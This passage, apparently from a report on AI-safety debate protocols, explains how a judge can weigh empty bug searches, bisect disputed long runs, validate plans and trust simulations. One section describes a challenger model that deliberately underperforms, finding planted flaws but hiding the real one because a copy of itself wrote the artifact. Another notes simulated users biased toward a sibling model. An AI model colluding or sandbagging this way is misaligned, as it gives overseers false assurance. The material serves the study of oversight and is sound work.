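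In general, let p be the chance of a flaw before the search and d the chance that the search would find the flaw if it existed. After a search that finds nothing, the chance of a flaw is

p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p).

The numerator is the chance that the flaw exists and the search misses it. The denominator is that chance plus the chance that there is no flaw.

| Chance d that the search would find the flaw | Chance of a flaw after no finding, starting from 30% |
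|---|---|
| 0.05 | 29% |
| 0.2 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 18% |
| 0.8 | 8% |
| 0.95 | 2% |

The formula assumes that a search of a sound artifact always comes back empty. But challengers can also produce false counterexamples, as the last section described, and some may survive the checks. If f is the chance that a search of a sound artifact produces a false counterexample that survives, the term 1 − p becomes (1 − p)(1 − f), and an empty search is less reassuring. With d at 0.2 and f at 0.1, an empty search lowers the chance of a flaw only from 30% to 28%. If f equals d, it doesn't lower the chance at all, because flawed and sound artifacts produce empty searches equally often. The passing tests in the code-review study by Guo and colleagues were nearly as uninformative.

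A judge might ask for several searches. If a bug exists and two independent searches each have a 20% chance of finding it, the chance that at least one does is 36%. Two empty searches would then reduce a 30% probability of a bug to about 21%. In practice, searches by models are far from independent. A single run of the model Muse Spark 1.3 found 15.9% of PROBE's bugs on average. Five independent runs at that rate would find about 58%, but the five runs that Paina and colleagues combined found only 26.7%.

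Switching to a different model finds few of the bugs that repeated searches miss. Other models found only about 5% of the bugs that none of nine runs of GPT-5.6 Luna found, compared with 87% of those that all nine runs found. After many searches that find nothing, another one should therefore add little evidence that there are no bugs, unless it works in a different way, for example by running the system under load instead of reading its code.

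A model checker that finishes its search without finding a failure has tried everything the model allows, so d is close to 1 for any flaw that the model represents. But the model may leave out the conditions that cause a real flaw. If the shop's model assumes that replies always arrive before the timer runs out, the checker will never find a double charge.

The checker may also stop at a fixed depth. *Agentic Model Checking* (2026) describes agents that drive such a tool on code. The tool either returns a concrete counterexample or proves that no violation occurs within a set number of steps. The same limit applies to designs. At Amazon, a search that stopped after 34 steps would have found no violation in the design that could lose data.

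### How much can many clean runs show?

Random testing allows a more exact statement. Suppose the neutral party runs the shop on n independent random orders and sees no failure. If each run fails with probability q, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − q)ⁿ. We want the largest q for which this result would not be surprising, which by convention means at least 5% likely.

If (1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, then n · ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small q, ln(1 − q) ≈ −q, so q ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n clean runs, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For 3,000 clean runs, the bound is about 0.1%.

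This holds only for inputs from the same distribution as the test inputs. If the harness chooses reply delays between 0 and 1 second, 3,000 clean runs are no evidence about a delay of 2.5 seconds. Even with realistic delays, the bound may be too weak for the claim. A shop that takes 100,000 orders a day could have a failure rate just under 0.1% and still charge almost 100 customers twice every day. A defender who claims that fewer than one order in a million is charged twice would need about 3 million clean runs.

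The rule of three also doesn't fit a fuzzer well, because a fuzzer chooses new inputs based on what earlier ones did. Böhme proposed an estimate based on a method that ecologists use to judge how many species they have yet to see. He treats each generated input as an animal and each path through the program as a species. If many paths have turned up exactly once, the fuzzer has probably missed many others, but if nearly every path has turned up many times, few are left to find.

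The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next input takes a new path is f₁/n, where n is the number of inputs so far and f₁ is the number of paths that exactly one input has taken. After 12 hours on the image library, AFL had run 63.6 million inputs and 447 paths had appeared once, so the chance was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours, it had run 124.8 million inputs and only 95 paths had appeared once, so the chance was about 8 in 10 million. AFL had found no crash by then. Under Böhme's definition, a new kind of crash has to come from a new path, so the estimate is also an upper limit on the chance that the next input reveals one.

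A related formula estimates how many paths exist in total. If S is the number of paths found so far and f₂ the number that exactly two inputs have taken, the total is about

S + f₁² / (2f₂).

After 12 hours, S was 4,944 and f₂ was 70, which gives roughly 6,370 paths, so AFL seemed to have found 78% of them. After a week, it had found 5,392, and the estimated total had fallen to 5,408. The early estimate was therefore about 18% too high, which was a cautious error because it suggested that more paths remained to be found. But *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) reports that Böhme and colleagues later showed that existing methods significantly underestimate the risk of undiscovered bugs in fuzzing that adapts to its results.

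A judge has to read any such estimate as covering only faults that the test oracle can detect on inputs that this fuzzer can produce from its starting files. The estimate leaves out the double charge if the fuzzer never delays a reply or the oracle checks only for crashes.

### Can a judge estimate the chance of success?

How much to update after an empty search depends on d, which the challenger has little reason to report honestly. A neutral party can try to measure d by inserting a different known flaw into each of several copies of the artifact and asking the challenger to search them under the debate's time and money limits. If the challenger finds 16 of 20 planted flaws, the natural estimate of d is 0.8.

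Twenty flaws are too few to estimate the detection rate precisely. The data would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.56 to 0.94. If the chance of a flaw was 30% before the search, finding nothing would lower it to somewhere between 3% and 16%. That range is still useful for many decisions, since even 16% is about half the starting chance.

More seriously, planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones. The usual way to plant flaws is to make many small changes to the code, such as replacing "less than" with "at most". *Mutation Analysis* (2022) argues that counting the changes that tests fail to catch gives the best estimate of the defects left in a program. The paper calls this an ordinal measure, meaning the count can rank programs by how many defects probably remain but doesn't give the probability that a particular flaw went unnoticed. Small changes are also the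 kind of local fault that agents in PROBE reported most. A challenger could find 95% of the planted flaws and still miss most flaws that involve two services.

For the shop, the neutral party would do better to plant flaws like the one in dispute. It could remove the payment service's check for repeated requests, or shorten the checkout service's timer so that it runs out before a normal reply arrives. Restoring bugs that maintainers have fixed would be even more realistic, though the fixes may be described in a model's training data.

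The neutral party also has to measure d on the artifact under dispute, because a figure from elsewhere can be badly wrong. In PROBE, the average share of bugs that agents found ranged from about 3% in sqlglot, a library for working with database queries, to over 40% in liquidjs, which fills in templates for web pages. If the chance of a bug was 30% before the search, finding nothing would lower it to about 29% in sqlglot and 20% in liquidjs.

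A weak debater's empty report can look just like one from a thorough search. When Cheng and colleagues ran Specula with Haiku, the agent often stopped early and declared the task done. Haiku found none of the 62 bugs that Opus found, so a judge who assumed it was as likely as Opus to find a bug would be badly misled. The record of the search can reveal some of this weakness. On average, the model checker could run only about half of the actions in the specifications Haiku wrote, so the search never covered the rest. A judge who saw that figure would have good reason to disregard the empty report.

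A debater that isn't trying is harder to detect than a weak one. The challenger in a zero-sum debate wins by finding a flaw, so it should have a reason to search hard. But two copies of the same model might both prefer that an artifact pass, for instance because that model wrote it. If such a challenger can recognise planted flaws, it can report all of them and not report the real one. The measured detection rate d would then be 1, while the true rate for the real flaw would be 0.

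Planted flaws may not be hard to recognise. While building REFUTE, Sinha and colleagues removed 21 programs in which contestants had deliberately hidden an error that appears only for one unlikely number, and they describe the hidden code as easy to spot. A neutral party can make planted flaws harder to recognise by restoring real past bugs and including copies with no planted flaw. It can also bring in a challenger from another developer, or ask the artifact's author for tests that would expose the disputed flaw. Even with these measures, a challenger could hold back only on the flaw that matters.

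Without a credible measurement, a judge has little basis for assuming that d is higher than the 0.2 or so that the best agent reached in PROBE, and it may be lower for a flaw between two services. A judge who initially saw a 30% chance that the shop charges some customers twice should therefore still put it at 25% or more after the challenger finds no failing run.

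## How can a judge settle a dispute about a run too long to repeat?

Two debaters who report different results for the same long run can narrow their dispute to a single step, so the judge has to check only that step. The protocol described earlier has a neutral party repeat every run, which works if a run takes minutes. But suppose the second debater simulates a year of the shop's orders, which takes a cluster of computers a week, and reports that one customer paid twice. The first debater runs the same simulation and reports no double charge. The run is too long for the judge to repeat.

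### Halving the dispute

Suppose the simulation has 1,048,576 steps. Each step turns the full state of the simulated shop (the waiting requests, the running timers and the charges so far) into the next state. The debaters agree on the starting state and disagree on the final one, so there must be a step where they agree on the state before it but not on the state after it.

To find the first step where the debaters' states differ, the judge asks both for the state after step 524,288, halfway through the run. If the states match, the judge searches the second half of the run, and otherwise the first half. The judge then asks for the state in the middle of that half, and so on. The table shows the search when the debaters' states differ from step 700,001 onwards.

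| Round | Compare the states after step | Result | Remaining stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 524,288 | Same | 524,288 to 1,048,576 |
| 2 | 786,432 | Different | 524,288 to 786,432 |
| 3 | 655,360 | Same | 655,360 to 786,432 |
| 4 | 720,896 | Different | 655,360 to 720,896 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 20 | 700,001 | Different | 700,000 to 700,001 |

Twenty rounds are enough because 2²⁰ = 1,048,576, and a run a thousand times as long would need only ten more. The judge then carries out one step from the state that both debaters accept. For example, an order's timer may have just run out, in which case the simulation's rules require the checkout service to resend the request. If the first debater's next state lacks the resent request, that debater's report is wrong.

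An honest debater always wins this exchange, because any state they accept is correct and only one next state can follow from it. If both debaters misreport the run, the judge exposes one of them but may accept the other's false result. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) notes this limit in its system for checking machine-learning computations.

The procedure comes from work on refereed delegation, in which a client with little computing power gives the same computation to several servers. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2013) showed in *Refereed delegation of computation* that the client can find the correct answer if at least one server is honest, and they built a prototype for ordinary Windows programs. According to *Refereed Learning* (2025), such protocols are simpler and much more efficient than those that rely on a single untrusted server.

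### What makes two runs comparable

A full state may take up gigabytes, so the debaters exchange hashes of states instead. A hash is a short string computed from data so that nobody can feasibly find two different pieces of data with the same hash. A debater who has sent a hash therefore can't later present a different state as the one behind it. At 32 bytes each, 20 hashes come to 640 bytes per debater.

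The judge doesn't need the full state for the final step either. Nehab and Teixeira (2022), in *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments*, describe the usual solution, a Merkle tree. The debater cuts the state into small pieces, hashes each piece, then hashes the hashes in pairs until only one is left. To prove that a piece belongs to the agreed state, the debater supplies the piece and the neighbouring hash at each level, and the judge recomputes the top hash.

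Both debaters must also start from the same inputs, and every step must be deterministic, meaning that the same state always leads to the same next state. Ordinary computer arithmetic can break this rule because the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Graphics processors split long sums among many cores, and different processor models may add the parts in a different order, so two honest debaters could get different hashes.

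Arun and colleagues wrote a library that forces every processor to perform operations in the same order. On one large graphics processor, it made a language model with a billion parameters 58% slower to run and 67% slower to train. On an older one with less memory, the slowdowns were 218% and 374%. These slowdowns are still small compared with the work of producing a cryptographic proof that the computation was correct, which takes at least 10,000 times as much computing as the computation itself.

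The debaters can save rounds by exchanging more states at a time. *BitVMX* (2024), a dispute system for Bitcoin, divides the remaining stretch into n parts in each round, so l rounds cover nˡ steps. With 32 parts, the million-step dispute takes 4 rounds instead of 20, but each debater sends 31 intermediate hashes per round.

### How blockchains use it

A blockchain such as Ethereum has many computers repeat every transaction, which makes computing on it expensive. An optimistic rollup carries out transactions elsewhere and posts their data and claimed results to the blockchain, so others can recompute the results and dispute them. *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (Teutsch and Reitwießner, 2019) adapted the halving procedure for such disputes.

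Optimism's *Fault proof VM* describes a system of this kind. A dispute first narrows to one block of transactions and then to one machine instruction, which a program on the blockchain executes. The Merkle tree covers 2⁶⁴ bytes of memory, about 18 billion gigabytes, but a proof of the content of one 32-byte piece is less than 2 kilobytes long. A dispute can go at most 73 levels deep, according to Optimism's *Fault proofs*.

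These systems make runs repeatable by restricting what a program can do. The disputed program can use only a minimal imitation of an operating system, and a separate server supplies any outside data. Base's *Cannon fault proof VM* describes a machine that imitates a single processor and executes one instruction per step, even if the program has several threads, so the order of events is the same for everyone.

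If anyone can join a dispute, a dishonest party can submit a thousand false results under a thousand names, and an honest party would have to refute them one by one. Nehab and Teixeira designed a tournament in which the honest party's effort grows only with the logarithm of the number of opponents, so refuting a thousand false results takes about as much work as ten disputes. A debate between two models doesn't have this problem, but one that allowed outside challengers would need something similar.

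### When some steps are judgments

The referee on a blockchain is a program, and every step has an exact rule. A plan or a review may also include steps that only a person can settle. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps students learn. The instructions tell the AI to find studies, drop those with clear methodological flaws and analyse the rest. Whether a study has a clear flaw is a judgment query, which the protocol sends to a person.

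They prove that halving still works. Debater A states what the middle of the work looked like, debater B chooses which half to dispute, and they repeat this until one step is left for the judge. The judge answers a fixed number of judgment queries, however long the work was. If the work takes T steps, the honest debater's effort grows in proportion to T log T. For 1,048,576 steps, that is about 20 times the effort of doing the work once, ignoring a constant factor. This holds even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, whereas the original debate proposal assumed that both sides had it.

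People don't all answer a judgment query the same way, so in another version of the protocol A states the probability of an answer. A might exclude a study and say that three quarters of raters would find a clear flaw in it. If B disputes this, the judge asks raters, and A wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to three quarters.

Small errors in these probabilities could add up over a long run. The theorem therefore assumes that if the probabilities for individual judgments change by at most δ, the probability of the final result changes by less than Kδ, for some number K. The number of queries grows with K², so the protocol saves effort only if K is well below the square root of T, which is 1,024 in the example. Even with K = 1, the protocol as written has the judge collect about 20 million answers for the disputed step. The constants behind that figure were chosen for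 the proof, and a practical system could probably manage with far fewer answers.

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count every bit the judge reads, from either the input or the debaters. They prove that for any problem debate can decide with an efficient judge, the judge needs to read only about log n bits, where n is the input length.

The proof treats the computation as a circuit of simple gates. One debater writes down the output of every gate, and the other names a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. Naming one gate out of 1,048,576 takes 20 bits. The judge reads these 20 bits plus the gate's claimed output and two inputs, 23 bits in total. No protocol can let the judge read far fewer bits when the answer depends on every input bit, because at most about 2ˡ positions can affect the verdict of a judge who reads l bits.

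The result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as an open problem whether debates between real language models would come close to this figure. Reading 23 bits also isn't the same as answering 23 questions, since a single disputed step could depend on a judgment that takes a person all afternoon.

All of these results need an honest and able opponent. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, instead look for methods that need only one untrusted AI system. Their methods work when a small share of wrong outside answers wouldn't change the result, because the judge can then check a random sample. If 1% of the answers can be wrong without changing the result, the judge needs to check on the order of 100. But one double charge in a million orders would disprove the claim "no order is ever charged twice." A random sample that small would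 almost certainly miss it, so the judge needs an opponent who can point to it.

### From a code change to a library version

Debaters can also narrow a dispute by argument, without comparing states. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) describes a debate about a pull request, a proposed change to a codebase.

1. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value on a certain input.
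2. The author traces the function on that input and argues that the value is right.
3. The reviewer disputes one step of the trace, a call to a library function.
4. The author quotes the library's documentation.
5. The reviewer answers that the production system uses a different version of the library from the one in the documentation.

The judge only has to look up which version is installed in production and doesn't need to understand the rest of the pull request.

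Being able to run the code would shorten this debate, but the debaters would still disagree about which starting state matches production. The author could run the function with the documented version of the library and honestly report the right value, while the reviewer runs it with the production version and honestly reports the wrong one. If the starting state includes the library, the debaters' hashes differ before the first step, so they have no agreed starting point from which to bisect the run.

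### When neither side can locate the error

Halving relies on the honest debater being able to run the whole computation. When a claim covers more cases than anyone can run, a dishonest debater can make an obfuscated argument, which breaks a false claim into many parts so that neither side can tell which part is false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite Beth Barnes, who described the problem in 2020 after it came up in debate experiments.

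Their example is a number x that is the product of two very large primes. A quick test shows both debaters that x isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. The dishonest debater claims that x is prime, splits the numbers below x into ten ranges, and claims that none contains a factor. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but can't tell which. If it picks a range, the dishonest debater splits that range into ten more, and the honest debater will almost certainly end up at a range that has no factor.

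Suppose a program crashes whenever its input is a factor of x other than 1 and x itself, where x is a number that both debaters know is composite but neither can factor. Both know that a failing input exists, but the challenger can't find one to submit as an executable counterexample.

The 2023 protocol avoids this problem by requiring the author to write out an argument so complete that a person could check every step. For a pull request, that would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works. Prover-estimator debate, introduced in the 2025 paper, requires less. One debater, Alice, breaks her claim into parts, and the other, Bob, only has to estimate the probability that each part is true. Alice then picks a part whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues with that part, and in the last round the judge settles the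 question directly. Alice's reward depends on how far off Bob's probability was.

In the example with x, Bob can say that each of the ten ranges has a 10% chance of containing the factor. Since Alice can't find the factor either, she will probably pick a range without one, and Bob's estimate will be off by only 10 percentage points. If she then splits that range into ten, his estimates for the smaller ranges will each be off by about 1 point. She earns almost nothing, even though Bob never found the error.

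For a pull request, this gives the author a reason to supply many tests. Bob may doubt that any single test shows the code is right, but many tests together can make it likely that the code is right. If the shop's author tests only replies that arrive within a second, Bob can give a low probability to the claim that slower replies cause no double charge, and the author then has to show that Bob's doubt is unreasonable. In the earlier protocol, by contrast, a challenger who finds no failing run barely changes the judge's estimate.

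### What the protocol assumes

Bob can also defeat a sound argument by doubting each part a little. If a conclusion needs all 100 parts to be true, and Bob gives each a 99% chance instead of 100%, the conclusion's probability falls to about 37%. If it needed only a majority of the parts, the same doubts would hardly matter.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the argument to be stable, meaning that if each part's probability changes by less than ε, the conclusion's probability changes by less than ρε, where ρ is a fixed number below 1. Without stability, an honest author may lose, but Bob can still do well on average against a wrong argument. The guarantee covers average rewards during training, so the judge can still get individual cases wrong.

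Claims about software are often unstable, because a single bad combination of parts is enough to refute "no order is ever charged twice". The paper proposes collecting several pieces of evidence for each part and taking a majority vote, but this works only if the pieces are independent enough that a mistake in one doesn't make mistakes in the others likely. If a thousand tests share a harness in which payment replies always arrive within a second, they will all miss a double charge caused by a slower reply. Repeated searches in PROBE found far fewer bugs than independent searches would have, which suggests that models' tests will often overlap in this way. If the author relies on voting, the protocol's safety depends on the evidence being independent, which the protocol can't check.

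Bob's workload is another limit, because the paper's bound on it contains the factor 2^(2q), where q is the number of parts in each round. With ten parts, this factor is about a million, so the bound is practical only for arguments that split into very few parts at a time. The paper reports no experiments, so Bob's workload in a real debate is unknown.

### Disputes that don't come down to a step

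Halving the run can start only if the debaters report different states. For example, both may accept that the card network recorded a reservation and a transfer, but disagree about whether that makes two charges. All their states then match, so comparing states can't settle the dispute, which is about the test oracle.

A run that depends on chance becomes repeatable once the debaters fix the random numbers, but neither debater should choose them alone. In the 2023 protocol, each debater supplies a number between 0 and 1, and the fractional part of their sum is used. The result is random as long as either number was random and neither side knew the other's in advance. To check a claim about the whole range of possible runs, such as that fewer than one order in a million is charged twice, the judge needs a large sample of runs.

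Deterministic simulation, described earlier, does the same for timing. The second debater can then show that a particular order of events leads to a double charge, and anybody can repeat the run. The first debater may still argue that this order never occurs in the real shop, where several machines work at once. Recording the real machines could help, but it may change the timing enough to make the failure disappear.

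A live service such as the payment provider may not give the same answer twice, so the debaters can record its replies and treat the recording as part of the fixed input. This is easy on a blockchain, because everybody can check outside data against hashes they already accept. For the shop, somebody has to vouch for the recording, and perhaps the provider could do this by signing each reply. The recording also contains replies only to requests that the checkout service actually sent. If the first debater argues that the current release would have sent the retry with the same identifying key, the recording has no reply to that request, and the judge can learn the answer only by asking the provider.

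## When does a simulated failure count against a plan?

A simulated failure counts against a plan when the simulator is right about whatever causes the failure. The neutral party can run the shop's real checkout service, but it can run a plan for a clinic or an evacuation only in a model of the world. The claim that such a plan fails therefore has two parts: the plan fails in the model, and the model matches the world in the ways that matter.

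Some kinds of model are easier to check against the world than others. A plan in a formal planning language leaves little to dispute, a simulated queue depends on estimated rates, and a simulation of people depends on assumptions that are hard to test. The studies below are evidence about how much to trust each kind of simulator, but none of them had two debaters arguing before a judge, so they are not evidence about how a judge would treat a simulator's results.

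### Plans that a program can check

The standard formal language for plans is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A PDDL domain lists the facts that can hold in the modelled world and the actions that change them. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before anyone can take it, and effects. A separate problem file gives the objects, the starting state s₀ and the goal. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) defines a plan as a finite sequence of actions a₀, …, aₙ, each of which must be possible in the state that the earlier ones have produced:

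sₜ₊₁ = γ(sₜ, aₜ),

where γ applies the effects of action aₜ to state sₜ.

For such plans, a validator called VAL checks that each action's preconditions hold when its turn comes and that the final state satisfies the goal. If the plan is invalid, VAL reports the first action whose preconditions fail, as *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) explains.

Suppose an evacuation plan sends an ambulance with one stretcher to a hospital's north door, loads patient A, loads patient B and drives off. Loading requires an empty stretcher, so VAL stops at the third action. The judge has to read only that action and one precondition, about as much as the single step left after repeatedly halving a long run.

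But the ambulance has one stretcher only because the domain file gives it one. Language models now often write these files too. In *PDDLCoder* (2026), an agent writes both the domain and the problem, then checks them with VAL and a planner, a program that searches for a plan. These checks catch syntax errors and goals that no sequence of actions can reach. They wouldn't catch a domain file that gives the ambulance two stretchers when the hospital's real ambulance has one, because that domain is still consistent, and the evacuation plan would pass.

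When a planner finds no plan, the reason also matters. If PDDLCoder's planner establishes that the problem has no solution, that result counts against every plan in that domain, and the planner returns details such as the actions it removed because their preconditions could never hold. If it runs out of time or memory, it reports only that, and the result shows only that the search found no plan.

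The defender may also answer a failed validation by fixing the plan. How well this works depends on the feedback the defender gets. In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025), no model solved any of the sliding-tile puzzles with a validator that kept it to legal moves. GPT-5-mini made nearly 47 legal moves on average to get about 6 moves closer to the goal. In *From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control* (2026), planners that received detailed feedback from checks at several levels of a physical control system completed 87.9% of tasks with GPT-5 and 76.4% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Success was lower when the planner received only simple messages.

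So the debaters need to say whether they disagree about one fixed plan or about whether any plan would work. VAL can refute the claim that a fixed plan works by finding one failing step, but the defender can repair that step and still be right that some plan works.

### Claims about a model

Simulated data are also strong evidence when the disputed claim is about a model, as it usually is in economic theory. *Theorist Toolbox* (Koren, 2026) describes a workflow in which Claude Opus 4.8 proposed results, OpenAI's Codex tried to refute them, and Koren decided which objections were sound. Two Monte Carlo audits ran alongside, generating random data from the model and measuring the outcomes.

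The test problem was to add incentives to an existing method that corrects grades for course difficulty, to stop students and instructors from exploiting easy courses and generous marks. In the underlying model, a student's performance in a course is the student's ability minus the course's difficulty, plus random noise.

Three of Claude's claims turned out to be false:

- Claude claimed that, under one version of the correction, a student could never gain from choosing an easy course. Codex found a small counterexample, which showed that this is true only on average.
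- Claude claimed that a payment scheme for instructors could balance its budget. Codex proved that it can't.
- Claude claimed that the correction is fair on average only if it ignores the student's own results. Codex and the simulated data showed that the ordinary correction is already fair on average. Any remaining bias in the simulation was about a quarter of its standard error, which is easily chance.

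An audit also supported a claim that survived. An instructor's best average grade came out at 3.40 regardless of what the simulated colleagues did.

The simulated data therefore helped to overturn one of the three claims, and a counterexample and a proof dealt with the others. Koren presents the work as a draft with one worked example and warns that each audit used a single random seed, so an unlucky draw could have confirmed something false. The simulated students did not have to resemble real ones, because every claim was about the model's students, but a university that wanted to adopt the scheme would have to check whether they do.

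### A clinic with one queue

A discrete-event simulation jumps from one event to the next, such as a patient arriving or a call ending. *Unlocking the Potential of Past Research* (2025) includes a small simulation of an urgent-care call centre that records how long each caller waits. It draws the gaps between calls from an exponential distribution, which makes calls arrive at random, and the length of each call from a triangular distribution that runs from 5 to 10 minutes and peaks at 7. This is sample code, so its numbers don't need to be right, but in a debate the opponent could challenge each of them.

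It is easier to check whether the program computes its own model correctly. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) to convert images of queuing networks* (2026) describes a language model that turned a diagram of a queueing network into a working simulation. After 100 runs, none of nine measures, such as the mean wait at each station, differed significantly from the exact mathematical answer. This is good evidence that the simulation matches the diagram, but it can't show that the diagram matches any real building.

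Now suppose that a clinic's plan promises a mean visit of under 30 minutes, including waiting. The clinic expects 9 patients an hour and has one doctor, who can see 10 an hour on average. For a single queue with random arrivals and exponentially distributed consultation lengths, the mean time a patient spends in the clinic is

W = 1/(μ − λ),

where λ is the arrival rate and μ is the rate at which the doctor can see patients. With λ = 9 and μ = 10, W is 1 hour, twice what the plan promises. The defender replies that the doctor can see 12 patients an hour. Then W is a third of an hour, or 20 minutes, and the plan works.

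Both debaters have used the same model correctly. The plan meets its target if 1/(μ − 9) is less than half an hour, so μ must be above 11, which means the average consultation must take less than about 5 minutes and 27 seconds. The challenger's figure implies 6 minutes and the defender's implies 5, so they now disagree only about the average consultation time, which somebody can measure with a stopwatch.

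Telling a mean of 5 or 6 minutes from the threshold with 95% confidence takes about 465 timings, or six or seven eight-hour days at 9 patients an hour. Exponentially distributed lengths have a standard deviation equal to their mean, so the average of n timings has a standard error equal to the mean divided by √n. Both 5 and 6 minutes differ from the threshold by one eleventh of their own value, so 1.96/√n has to be below 1/11.

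This works only if both debaters accept the rest of the model. The table shows the mean visit length in minutes, calculated from standard queueing formulas, under different assumptions about how patients arrive and how much consultations vary.

| Arrivals | Consultations | 10 an hour | 11 an hour | 12 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random lengths | 60 | 30 | 20 |
| Random | All the same length | 33 | 18 | 12.5 |
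| Evenly spaced | Random lengths | 31 | 16 | 11 |
| Evenly spaced | All the same length | 6 | 5.5 | 5 |

At 10 patients an hour, the plan still fails if the judge changes either assumption alone, though only by a few minutes. If both change, nobody waits. A judge who varied one assumption at a time would wrongly conclude that the failure doesn't depend on them. The last row is an ideal, since patients don't arrive exactly on time and some need longer than others, but waits at a clinic with a good appointment system might fall somewhere between those in the rows.

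The formula also describes a clinic that never closes. At 9 arrivals and 10 services an hour, the queue would need more than a day to approach its long-run length, but this clinic starts every morning with an empty waiting room. On a rough calculation, the mean visit over an eight-hour day is closer to half an hour than to an hour. The challenger's figure of 60 minutes is therefore much too high, which simulating separate days would have shown.

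### When language models play the people

The clinic's plan might also depend on whether patients accept a phone call instead of a visit, or understand the booking message. A debater can simulate the patients with a language model, which is cheap and fast. Several studies from 2026 compare people simulated this way with real people.

The largest test is by Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They had 451 people play customers in 165 airline and retail tasks with the same AI agent, and compared them with 31 language models in the same role. The best model scored 76.0 on a 0 to 100 index of how closely the simulated customers' behaviour and ratings match people's. People scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The models were too cooperative, gave all their information at the start and seldom complained when the agent made a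 mistake, so the agent succeeded more often with them than with people. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic, so newer models alone may not close the gap.

When simulated customers are easier to please than real ones, a plan that fails with them would probably fail with real customers too, while success with them is weak evidence that the plan works. But simulated customers aren't always easier to please. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that, compared with real users, simulated ones made the agent look too good on moderately difficult tasks and too bad on hard ones. Changing the model that played the user also moved the agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. If a booking system has to work for 80% of patients and works for 75% of simulated ones, the shortfall may come from the model chosen to simulate them.

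Simulated people can also produce effects that don't exist. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews a comparison by Cui and colleagues of 156 published experiments. Depending on the model, language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects found in people and produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. A simulator with both rates would be useless for deciding whether an effect is real, because it would produce a significant result about equally often either way.

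These simulations reproduce averages well but variation poorly. In *LLM Agents as Social Scientists* (2026), the sizes of the main simulated effects correlated closely with those in human experiments (r = 0.915), but the simulated responses varied 20 to 300 times less than people's. This is a serious fault when simulating a queue, because patients who all behave alike push the clinic towards the bottom row of the table, where the plan looks safe at any speed.

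A match at the group level isn't enough to show that a simulation is accurate either. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) describes agents that matched people's overall level of cooperation in repeated games but behaved differently from people individually. Studies also often lack a human baseline. Of 21 papers that *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) reviews, 7 had none, including studies of market dynamics and opinion polarisation.

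A biased simulator may also pass the usual checks. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) made a simulated user give more favourable feedback to one chosen agent. This changed the agents' scores and rankings, but none of the three sets of tests for user simulators detected the bias. In a debate, the same bias could arise unintentionally if the model playing the patients prefers a plan written by another copy of itself, so neither debater's model should play the patients.

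Hullman and colleagues say that one of the better uses of simulated people is to find things to check. If the challenger's simulated patients misread the booking message, the neutral party can show the message to twenty real patients that afternoon, and the debaters can argue about what those patients did.

Another is statistical calibration, which combines many simulated answers with a smaller number of real ones. Suppose 70% of 10,000 simulated patients accept a phone call. The neutral party also asks 200 real patients, simulates the same 200, and finds that 53% of the real patients accept, compared with 68% of the simulated ones. The simulation is 15 points too high, so the corrected estimate is 55%. If the 200 are a fair sample of the clinic's patients, this correction removes the simulator's bias but not the uncertainty from asking only 200 people. The simulated answers help only to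 the extent that they predict the real ones.

### What courts ask of a simulation

Courts have long dealt with rival simulations, and two cases from Washington State centered on the same car accident simulator, PC-Crash.

In *State of Washington v. Kevin Michael Phillips* (FindLaw), a car left the road and hit a telephone pole. The prosecution's expert used PC-Crash to estimate that it was travelling at about 80 mph, while the defence's expert calculated 60 mph from the tyre marks. The appeal court accepted the program for this purpose. It said that complaints about how the expert had used the program affected the weight of his evidence but were not a reason to exclude it.

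The other case is *State v. Sipin* (2005), from the Court of Appeals of Washington. Two men had been thrown from a convertible, one died, and the question was who had been driving. The prosecution's expert used a program called PC-Crash, adjusting speeds and turns until the simulated car followed the tyre marks, then simulating how the two bodies had moved inside the car. Researchers had compared PC-Crash with staged collisions between vehicles and had tested its model of a pedestrian hit by a car, but nobody had tested it for people inside a car that hits several things. Its manual warned that above 25 mph a simulated body could pass through the car's outline and rebound unrealistically. The court reversed the conviction and ordered a new trial.

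In Sipin, the court cited a test that other courts had applied. Under that test, the computer must be working properly. The inputs and equations must be complete and accurate enough, and the other side must get to see them. The relevant scientists must accept the program for the particular situation at hand. This last condition separates the two cases, and it also applies to the clinic. Accurate predictions of waits on ordinary weekdays don't show that a simulator can predict them during a flu outbreak.

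The expert had tuned the simulation until it matched the tyre marks, so the match was not independent evidence that the simulation was right. It was no evidence at all about bodies inside the car.

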